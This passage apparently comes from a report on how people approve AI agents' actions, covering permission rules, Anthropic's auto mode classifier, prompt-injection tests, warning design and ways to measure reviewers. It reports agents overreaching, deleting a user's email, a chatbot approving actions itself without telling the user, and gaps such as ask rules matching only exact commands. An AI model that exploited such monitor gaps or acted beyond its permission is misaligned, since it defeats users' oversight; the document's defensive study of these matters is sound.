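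Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated answers and propose a rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Rules for whole categories also require the harness to classify tools correctly. When Yan tested software that classifies tools on 120 examples that people had labelled, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to a person lowered this to 11%, but raised the share of tools that triggered an unnecessary stop or request from 4% to 7%.

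### Rules that allow almost anything

Programmers who see many requests tend to make the opposite mistake. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for a whole programming language, such as Python.

A rule that allows Python permits nearly as much as a rule that allows everything, though it looks more limited, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. These users gave up almost all of their decisions in advance, unlike Yan's participants, who kept nearly every decision for themselves.

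### What an automated reviewer checks

Anthropic built auto mode to address both problems. It first applies the user's own rules, then allows most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder. It sends the rest, mainly shell commands and network access, to a second model called the classifier. Auto mode ignores very broad user rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, because they would let the agent skip the classifier.

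The classifier considers what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's documentation lists the actions the classifier blocks by default, including mass deletion from cloud storage, changes to live systems, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Permission has to be specific, so if a user says "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) without naming the branch, the classifier still blocks the action.

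The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material that its tools return. As Anthropic explains in its account of building auto mode, this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action and keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier. It also means the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

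The classifier works in two stages to limit mistaken blocks. The first stage makes a quick decision and tends to block when in doubt, and the second reconsiders only what the first has blocked. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached:

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
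| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the mistaken blocks but let more overreach through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but too readily concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes does not give the agent permission to overwrite their history. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and the classifier has since moved to a newer model.

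### When the decision returns to the person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

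Yan's automated reviewer passed questionable actions to a person without blocking them first. In auto mode, most decisions that reach the user concern actions the classifier has already blocked. This makes good use of the user's attention, because few of these requests are about routine actions. But the user can correct only the mistaken blocks that reach them, because a harmful action that the classifier allows runs without anyone seeing it first.

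OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. When Michael and Roesner examined Codex in May and June 2026, Auto-review was off by default, and users could switch it on or off at any time. But it covered every tool in a session, so a user could not have it review file edits while approving every email personally.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the default on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations that use a special configuration for American health-privacy law. The safety results Anthropic published with the change come only from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for apps that people use for other kinds of work.

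### How strong is the case for auto mode?

Among the flagged sessions Anthropic compared, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap was similar at every level of severity.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so a difference in flagging rates could explain the gap.

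Many users have rules that let any Python command run without a request, and those rules apply in Manual mode but not in auto mode. Some of the harmful actions in the manual group may therefore have run without anyone approving them. In that case, the comparison would reflect the danger of broad rules more than the judgement of people who read requests.

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, with 72 attacks repeated ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. This mostly reflects a difference between the models:

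| Success rate of attacks | With automated reviewer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate by about 70%. The test therefore can't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI has also released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

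Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a harder test of the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be lower.

Together, these results are reasonable evidence that auto mode is safer than a person who approves requests by habit. They don't show that it is safer than a person who receives a few well-chosen requests with good information, and Anthropic has not published that comparison.

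### Less effort can mean less transparency

An automated reviewer saves the user effort by making decisions they may never see. Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they examined tended towards one of two extremes. Some kept the user in control but constantly asked for approval. For instance, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance.

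Other products seldom asked for approval and gave users little control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking, though the chat mode needed permission to do so. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but under it the chatbot sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user, and in one case it created an email draft this way. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely.

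An unsent draft does little harm. The greater problem is that a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably believe they would be asked to approve every action, and might not look for mistakes elsewhere. Codex's Auto-review was clearer because users had to switch it on. A harness can also save users effort without hiding anything, for example by marking each action that a model approved on their behalf.

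Research prototypes have not solved the problem either. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 try to reduce the work of setting permissions, mostly by letting users write rules in ordinary language or by having a model predict them. Eleven express the rules precisely and formally, and 12 have the deterministic enforcement described earlier, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did. Michael and Roesner could not examine the commercial products' internal workings, and the products' behaviour may have changed since.

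### What to keep for a person

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally fits the rule for when to ask. If auto mode blocks 89% of the harmful actions in the earlier example before they reach a person, the chance that a remaining action is harmful falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. Asking a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $3,600.

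For weaker reviewers, the threshold is much higher. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $36,000. Losing a customer database could easily cost more than that, but few mistakes in routine actions would. These rare, high-stakes actions also justify more work on the request itself, such as running the command in a staging copy first, because a better request raises d where mistakes are most expensive.

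In Claude Code, a user can keep a decision for themselves with an "ask" rule, which triggers an approval request even in auto mode. A rule for `git push`, for example, would stop the agent each time it tried to use that command to publish code to a shared repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules match a command as written, so an agent that reached the same result with a different command might not trigger the request.

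A user can also tell the agent "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block attempts to deploy. But the classifier rereads that instruction from the conversation at every check, so the block can be lost if compaction removes the instruction while shortening the conversation. Summer Yue blamed compaction when her agent deleted her email. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

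## How to interrupt the reviewer and which answers to offer

An "ask" rule can stop the agent, but the request then has to influence a person who may be busy with something else. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model of how warnings work. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a screen, and the recipient must notice it, understand it, believe it and be motivated enough to act. Any of these stages can be a bottleneck, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, so better wording won't help if nobody sees the request.

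The plumber's bill could go wrong at every stage:

| Stage | How the request could fail |
|---|---|
| Attention | The request opens behind the window the user is working in. |
| Comprehension | The user sees an account number but doesn't realise that it is new. |
| Attitudes and beliefs | The user reads that the number is new but assumes this is another false alarm. |
| Motivation | The user has doubts but doesn't want to spend ten minutes phoning the plumber. |
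| Behaviour | The user means to refuse but presses Enter, which approves the payment. |

Wogalter and colleagues also divide a warning's message into four parts: a word that attracts attention, the hazard, its consequences, and what to do about it. For the plumber's bill, these could be "New account number", "This number came from an email received today", "You may not get the money back" and "Call the plumber on a number you already have". Approval requests often leave out the last part, and people can't tell from buttons marked "approve" and "deny" which one to choose. Designers can shorten a request by leaving out any part that the others make obvious.

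Warnings also work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were using. This suggests asking for approval just before the payment and putting the warning beside the account number instead of at the top of the screen.

### Warnings that block the task

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, used C-HIP to study why people ignore browser warnings about phishing, in which a fake website collects personal information. Sixty people took part in a laboratory study that they believed was about online shopping, and bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers emailed them a fake message about an order, with a link to a fake login page.

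Internet Explorer and Firefox both had active warnings, which blocked the page until the person chose whether to continue. Internet Explorer also had a passive warning, a small box over the page that the person could only dismiss.

| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
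| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning was no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the person was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once in this way. But the active warnings also recommended a course of action, so interruption may not explain the whole difference.

Interruption alone was not enough, because both active warnings interrupted people and one worked much better. Half of the people in the active Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for less serious problems, and many people confused the two. Nearly everyone who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it, so they had noticed the warning but didn't believe it. One person trusted the warning but went ahead because it offered a way to continue,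 explaining, "I figured it couldn't be that bad." An "approve" button could give the same impression of an agent's action. The groups were small, and people were assigned according to the browser they already used, so the size of the difference between the two warnings is uncertain.

An approval request always stops the agent, but the person may not see it if it's in another window, or may answer it by accident if it appears while they are typing. A harness should therefore bring an urgent request to the front and ignore any keys pressed in the first moment after it appears. Li and colleagues likewise recommend warnings that interrupt people and are easy to check.

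### How often people override warnings

People heed some warnings far more often than laboratory studies had suggested. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to about 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Some warnings concerned phishing or malware (harmful software). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that its connection to a website was secure.

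| Warning | Overridden in Firefox | Overridden in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, because they come from a list of known dangerous sites with very few errors. SSL warnings often come from harmless sites that are badly configured, which may be why people override them more. Ordinary approval requests are more like SSL warnings, since most of them concern safe actions, so the low override rates for malware warnings are a poor guide to how people will treat approval requests.

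A second "Are you sure?" after an approval is unlikely to help much unless it adds new information. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide once and then click through whatever remains. In Firefox, about 85% of the people who reached the final SSL confirmation accepted it. Requiring more clicks did not consistently go with fewer overrides. Chrome users overrode SSL warnings much more often than Firefox users, and doing so took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. But Chrome users also overrode malware and phishing warnings more often, even though those took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

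### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Felt then worked with a team at Google to improve Chrome's SSL warning (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). They replaced technical terms with short, simple sentences. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". They call this opinionated design because the warning's appearance recommends one choice.

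They tested the text and the design separately on real warnings in early versions of Chrome:

| Text | Design | Stayed away from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design nearly doubled the share of people who stayed away, while the new text had almost no effect by itself. After the grey version reached ordinary users, the share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

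The new text hardly improved understanding. In a separate survey, people chose between two descriptions of what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% with the old one, but guessing would have produced 50%. When asked which information a hacker could see on a bank's website, only 18% correctly chose bank statements alone, whichever text they saw. Most people thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

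Felt and colleagues preferred that users understand a warning but accepted obedience as a fallback. That fallback is sensible if leaving the site is usually easy and safe, but it suits approval requests poorly because refusing them is usually wrong. If a similar redesign raised refusals from 31% to 58% for harmful and safe requests alike, then among 1,000 requests with 5 harmful ones, it would stop one or two more harmful actions and block about 270 more safe ones. The harness should make refusal the prominent answer only for a specific reason, such as a new account number that doesn't match the saved one.

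### Asking at once, in batches or for a whole plan

In a 2008 study, the computer scientists Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey compared notifications that arrived immediately with notifications that software held until a natural break in the person's task. People were less frustrated and reacted faster when the notifications came at a break.

A harness could wait until the user has finished writing a message before asking about a payment. Unlike an ordinary notification, which can usually wait, an approval request may hold up the agent until the user answers. A short delay does little harm if the agent has other work to do, but the harness should interrupt if the agent is about to miss a deadline.

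Asking about each action immediately lets the reviewer see one action with complete, current details. Batching replaces many interruptions with one. It can also make a problem easier to see, since twelve payments of $90 look less routine in a list that shows their total. Batching also increases the share of reviews that contain something to refuse. If one request in 200 is harmful and the harness randomly groups requests into batches of 20, almost one batch in ten contains a harmful request.

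Batching helps only if the reviewer looks at each item. A request to "approve 20 calendar changes" might include 18 new colour labels, a deleted meeting and an invitation that sends confidential notes to an outsider. The heading hides these differences, and an "approve all" button turns 20 decisions into one. Batching also hides how actions depend on each other. The agent may have proposed the tenth step assuming that the reviewer would approve the first nine, so refusing the third can make the rest pointless or harmful.

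The safest batches contain only actions of the same kind that the harness can reverse, with any unusual ones listed first and given their own buttons. Payments to new accounts and messages to new recipients should stay out of batches. If the reviewer refuses one item, the harness should hold every action that depends on it.

A reviewer can use a plan to decide questions such as whether the agent should pay the bill at all. But the plan can't show an account number that the agent hasn't found yet, so approving "pay the plumber" should not also approve whatever number the agent finds later. For long tasks, the checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues tested are a middle option between approving a plan and checking everything at the end.

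### The answers a reviewer can give

Two buttons force the reviewer to express several decisions as "yes" or "no". Someone who refuses the plumber's payment might object to the amount, distrust the account number or need more time. More answer options would let the harness respond to each of these.

| Answer | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Allow once | Run this exact payment and nothing else. |
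| Allow always | Create a standing rule with visible limits, such as payments to this account of up to $500. |
| Refuse this action | Block the payment, but let the agent propose another way to settle the bill. |
| Rule out the approach | Block every payment to this account, whichever tool the agent uses. |
| Edit | Replace the account number with the saved one, then check the new payment from the beginning. |
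| Ask for evidence | Hold the payment while the harness finds last year's invoice. |
| Pass to someone else | Send the request and its evidence to the person who maintains the supplier list. |

Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing an entire approach. Without that distinction, an agent that is refused a $480 payment might try two payments of $240. The harness itself has to enforce the broader refusal and recognise when a different tool would have the same effect.

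An edited request needs the same checks as a new one. The reviewer may mistype the amount, and correcting the account number doesn't help if the plumber never sent the invoice. The harness should show the final version before running it.

An option to request evidence is useful only for information that takes time to find. Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". Chrome described the specific error in the main text, and the share of people who continued past the warning ranged from 57% to 82% depending on the error. Firefox left these details to a later dialog, where the type of error made little difference. The source of the account number therefore belongs on the first screen. The harness, not the agent, should supply any extra evidence the reviewer requests.

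Seven equally prominent buttons would slow down every decision, but people may never find an answer hidden in a menu. A reasonable compromise is to show "allow once", "refuse" and one answer that fits the request, such as "use saved account number". None of these studies tested different sets of answers, so the best number to show is unknown.

### The cost of "allow always"

"Allow always" saves future effort, so an impatient reviewer has a reason to choose it even when only the current action is safe. Firefox made the permanent choice even easier by ticking a box marked "permanently store this exception" by default in the dialog for overriding an SSL warning. People cleared the box in only 21.3% of the dialogs they opened. Some who left it ticked may have wanted a permanent exception, but others probably just left the default unchanged.

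Leaving out the permanent choice also has a drawback, because people have to answer the same warning repeatedly. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warnings. Firefox saves the exception, so this person would see two warnings and override one. Chrome did not save exceptions at the time, so the same person would see ten warnings and override nine. The extra warnings would not change which sites the person visited, and they might teach the person to ignore warnings in general.

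The permanent choice should therefore exist but never be the default. The harness could offer it after the reviewer has allowed the action once, and state its limits in full: "Also allow payments to this account of up to $500 until 31 December?" Asking separately makes a hurried reviewer less likely to create a lasting rule just to dismiss one request. The rule also needs to be easy to find and cancel.

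### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a request, it should normally end without the action running, as in OpenClaw and YoloFS. Egelman and colleagues call this "failing safely" and saw it protect two people who never read the warning. The two people closed the window, clicked the email link again and met the same warning, four or five times. They thought the website was broken and never gave it their passwords.

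However, the harness shouldn't treat silence as a deliberate refusal. If it tells the agent "the user refused", the agent may abandon a bill that the user still wants to pay. The harness should instead report that the request expired, let the agent continue with unrelated work and, if there is a deadline, remind the user or contact a named substitute. If the user approves the next morning, the harness should check the details again before it pays.

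Waiting for approval can also cause harm, such as a late fee or a missed medical appointment. An organisation can decide in advance what the agent may do if the reviewer doesn't reply in time, such as paying a known supplier up to a fixed amount. The agent then follows a rule that somebody chose, instead of treating silence as consent.

### When a second reviewer helps

For the most serious actions, a harness could require two people to approve. If they decide independently, the unsafe approval rate for the pair is

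U = u₁ × u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two reviewers' own rates. Two reviewers who each approve 40% of harmful requests would together approve only 16%. But if each approves 95% of safe requests, together they approve only about 90%. Among the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, the second reviewer would on average stop about one more harmful action and block about 47 more safe ones. This is too expensive for routine requests but could be worthwhile before an agent deletes a customer database.

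The formula fails if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode alone missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands, and 10.4% got past both auto mode and the testers. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 9.5% would have got past both, so the testers lowered the miss rate by 0.6 percentage points instead of about 1.5.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that this prevents more errors than a single check. One reason may be that the second check is often not independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a children's hospital. Most followed the rule requiring a second check, but the second nurse usually already knew what the first had found, and these shared checks made little difference to errors.

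Showing "Approved by Maria" to the second reviewer can easily create the same problem, so the approval screen should hide Maria's answer until the second person has decided. Each reviewer also needs to know that their own refusal is enough to stop the action, or each may rely on the other to be careful.

Two people who decide separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. A convincing forgery of the plumber's email, for example, may fool both readers. A better second check uses a different source. One person can compare the request with the invoice while the other calls the plumber on the number from last year's bill.

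## Testing whether an approval step works

An organisation that adds a second reviewer, or redesigns its approval screen, needs to find out whether the change stops more harmful actions. The easiest number to collect is the approval rate, because the harness logs every answer. But suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 5 | 5 | 0 |
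| Safe requests refused, of 995 | 25 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 0% | 100% |

Reviewer A stops every harmful action and Reviewer B stops none, yet they have the same approval rate and almost the same legitimate approval rate. Only the unsafe approval rate distinguishes them, and the harness can't calculate it from the log alone because the log doesn't show which five requests were harmful.

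### Five measures to use together

Besides the unsafe and legitimate approval rates, Hossain and colleagues measured decision time, comprehension and confidence in their study of the ledger.

Decision time shows how much of a reviewer's limited attention each request takes. Comprehension questions, such as who will receive the file, help explain mistakes. If reviewers approve a harmful request without understanding it, the designer should improve the description. If they understand it and still approve it, they may have forgotten the user's restriction or may not care about it, and a clearer description won't help much.

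Confidence matters because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to ask for evidence or pass the request to someone else. A well-calibrated reviewer who is 90% sure is right nine times out of ten. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result (1 if the decision was right, 0 if it was wrong). A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 for a right decision and 0.81 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

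The Brier score improved with each version of the screen, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that people were better calibrated with the ledger than with the log. But the score also improves when people get more decisions right, even if their calibration stays the same. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows the score of someone who always gave the group's average accuracy as their confidence.

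| Screen | Correct decisions | Brier score | Score from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 68.3% | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Exact details | 73.3% | 0.187 | 0.196 |
| Details, instructions and log | 77.5% | 0.164 | 0.174 |
| Ledger | 80.8% | 0.143 | 0.155 |

Higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so there is little sign that the ledger made people better at knowing when they were wrong. A more direct test is to compare people's confidence in their right and wrong decisions.

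Asking reviewers how carefully they work can't replace these measures. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use AI about times they had accepted its output without checking. Some had skipped the check on purpose, but others realised only later that they had skipped it, and one said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

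### Separating judgement from caution

A reviewer can refuse more harmful requests by judging them better or by refusing more of everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones and the criterion (c) measures how readily the reviewer refuses requests in general.

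A higher d′ means better judgement, and a lower c means that the reviewer refuses more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses both measures to study AI-assisted decisions and argues that identical overall performance can hide different patterns of error. It also finds that expertise does not protect people from biases that the system's design introduces.

Hossain and colleagues don't report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from their pooled results:

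| Screen | Harmful refused | Safe refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with the ledger seem to have judged requests better and also refused more readily. If people who saw only the short description had refused 75.8% of the harmful requests only by being more cautious, without getting better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, they would also have refused about 29% of the safe ones, twice the share that people with the ledger refused.

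These figures are rough. Pooling treats the 20 people who used each screen as one person with one criterion. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the rise from 1.26 to 1.77 would run from about zero to 1.1, and the difference between the log and the ledger could easily be due to chance.

The calculation also fails for a reviewer who refuses every harmful request, as Reviewer A did, because d′ is then infinite. With only five harmful requests, a perfect score is too easy to get by luck for d′ to be reliable.

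### Planted threats at airports

The unsafe approval rate is hard to measure in real work because harmful requests are rare and nobody may ever discover the ones that people approved. Airports have the same problem with bombs, and many use threat image projection (TIP) to deal with it. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle behind TIP to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

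TIP software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records whether the screener caught or missed each test image.

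*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. Some test images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from real differences between screeners.

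About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. The recommended minimum is 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 tests, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

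The study has two gaps that matter for approval requests. Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They also had no usable data on false alarms, so they couldn't calculate d′, and a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

Some test images look artificial, which may teach screeners to spot tests instead of threats. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images from an airport's threat image projection system. Threats at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

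### What the tests cost

Each time screeners catch a planted threat, they have to look at the same bag again. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2005 that the United States shut down TIP immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials feared that it would cause delays, and panic if screeners mistook the images for real threats. They began bringing it back in October 2003.

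Tests can also undermine trust. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see test threats may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no test image. Screeners also have reason to see TIP as surveillance. It also serves to identify officers whose threat detection is too poor, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

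The US Transportation Security Administration did not consider TIP alone an adequate measure of an individual's performance, but GAO found that security directors for over 60% of the airports in its survey used TIP data to evaluate individuals or planned to. Researchers have studied how this affects screeners' trust much less than how well TIP measures their detection.

### Planting approval requests

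A harness can plant tests in the same way. It shows the reviewer an invented harmful request, reveals the test as soon as they respond, and runs nothing even if they approve. Anthropic did much the same, though only for a study, when it swapped the text of one request in each tester's session.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, someone who answers 54 requests a day would see about three tests every two days and, at 33 seconds each, spend less than a minute a day on them. But completing 100 tests would take 64 working days, which is slow if the organisation wants to know whether last week's redesign worked.

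Trust would be harder to protect. If one real request in 200 is harmful, the reviewer would see about six planted threats for every real one. They could reasonably guess that an attempt to delete the customer database was another test. The reviewer should refuse either way, but if they believe it was a test, they may not report a real attack. The harness should therefore show after each refusal whether the request was real.

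Reviewers should also be told in advance that there will be tests. Employees can agree to this as part of the job, but a home user who discovers that a dangerous request was only a test may stop believing the harness's warnings.

The harness should also plant some unusual but safe requests. Otherwise someone who refuses anything odd would get full marks, the same flaw TIP had at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. A colleague can also recheck a random sample of real requests, including ones the reviewer approved, to find mistakes the tests don't cover.

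Planted requests test only the reviewer. Airports use covert tests that also check the rest of the process, including bag searches. A team could test an agent similarly by running it in a staging environment, giving it a document that contains a prompt injection, and seeing whether the harness, the automated reviewer or the person stops the resulting action.

### How many tests are enough

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. If a reviewer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all of n planted requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 requests, that chance falls to 5% when

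p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A reviewer who catches all 30 harmful requests in a test could still, at 95% confidence, be missing almost one harmful request in ten. For longer tests with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmful requests tested, or about 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. One miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Testing a reviewer with thirty planted payments doesn't show whether they would notice an agent leaking a password. An organisation with ten reviewers can reach 300 tests quickly by combining their results. The combined results are useful for judging the approval screen, but they could hide one reviewer who approves everything.

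Comparing two screens takes even more tests. People approved 32.5% of harmful requests with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a study would need about 450 harmful requests for each screen, while Hossain and colleagues had 120. The true requirement is higher because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

### What laboratory studies distort

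Half the requests in the ledger study were harmful, and people refuse more readily when harmful requests are common, so the study's refusal rates are unlikely to last in real use. If only 5 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer with the same refusal rates would refuse about 4 harmful requests and 141 safe ones, and most users would soon become less strict.

If users become less strict, they can approve many more harmful requests. Suppose the ledger's users kept their d′ of 1.77, but their criterion rose from 0.19 to 1.0. They would refuse only about 3% of safe requests, but their approval rate for harmful ones would rise from 24.2% to about 55%, the same as for people in the study who saw just a short description. The ledger would still be the better screen if the short description also did worse in real use, but the 24.2% rate doesn't predict how many harmful requests the ledger's users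 would approve there.

Airport research has a similar problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues put threats in 25% of the images in their simulation, while the threat image projection (TIP) system that Buser and colleagues studied put them in 2.9% of bags.

The people and the stakes differ from those in real use too. Hossain and colleagues note that professional reviewers who rarely encounter violations may behave differently from their volunteers. Volunteers could be careless because they lose nothing if an invented auditor receives the wrong invoices, but they also have no deadline or other work to rush them. Each made 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, which is too short for much habituation.

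Comparisons between screens probably carry over to real use better than the rates themselves, since people in every group face the same artificial conditions. But a striking new screen may do well for 12 decisions and lose its advantage after several hundred. A harness maker could check this by randomly assigning real users to different screens for several weeks, as Google did with its browser warnings, and planting the same tests in each group.

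### What Article 14 requires

Some organisations in the European Union will have to show that their human oversight works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but are unlikely to include one that pays a household's plumber.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text current as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. The Act does not specifically require approval before each action, and Article 14 sets no maximum unsafe approval rate.

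It does list what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second column below lists evidence that an organisation could collect for an approval step, but it is not a legal test.

| Article 14 requires that people can | Evidence that could support this |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Unsafe and legitimate approval rates on planted requests, with the number of tests and the kinds of harm |
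| Remain aware of automation bias | How often reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries, and how confident they are when they miss one |
| Interpret the output correctly | Answers to questions about what an action would change and for whom |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Tests of whether a refusal still holds when the agent tries another tool |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Timed stop drills, including what half-finished work remains |

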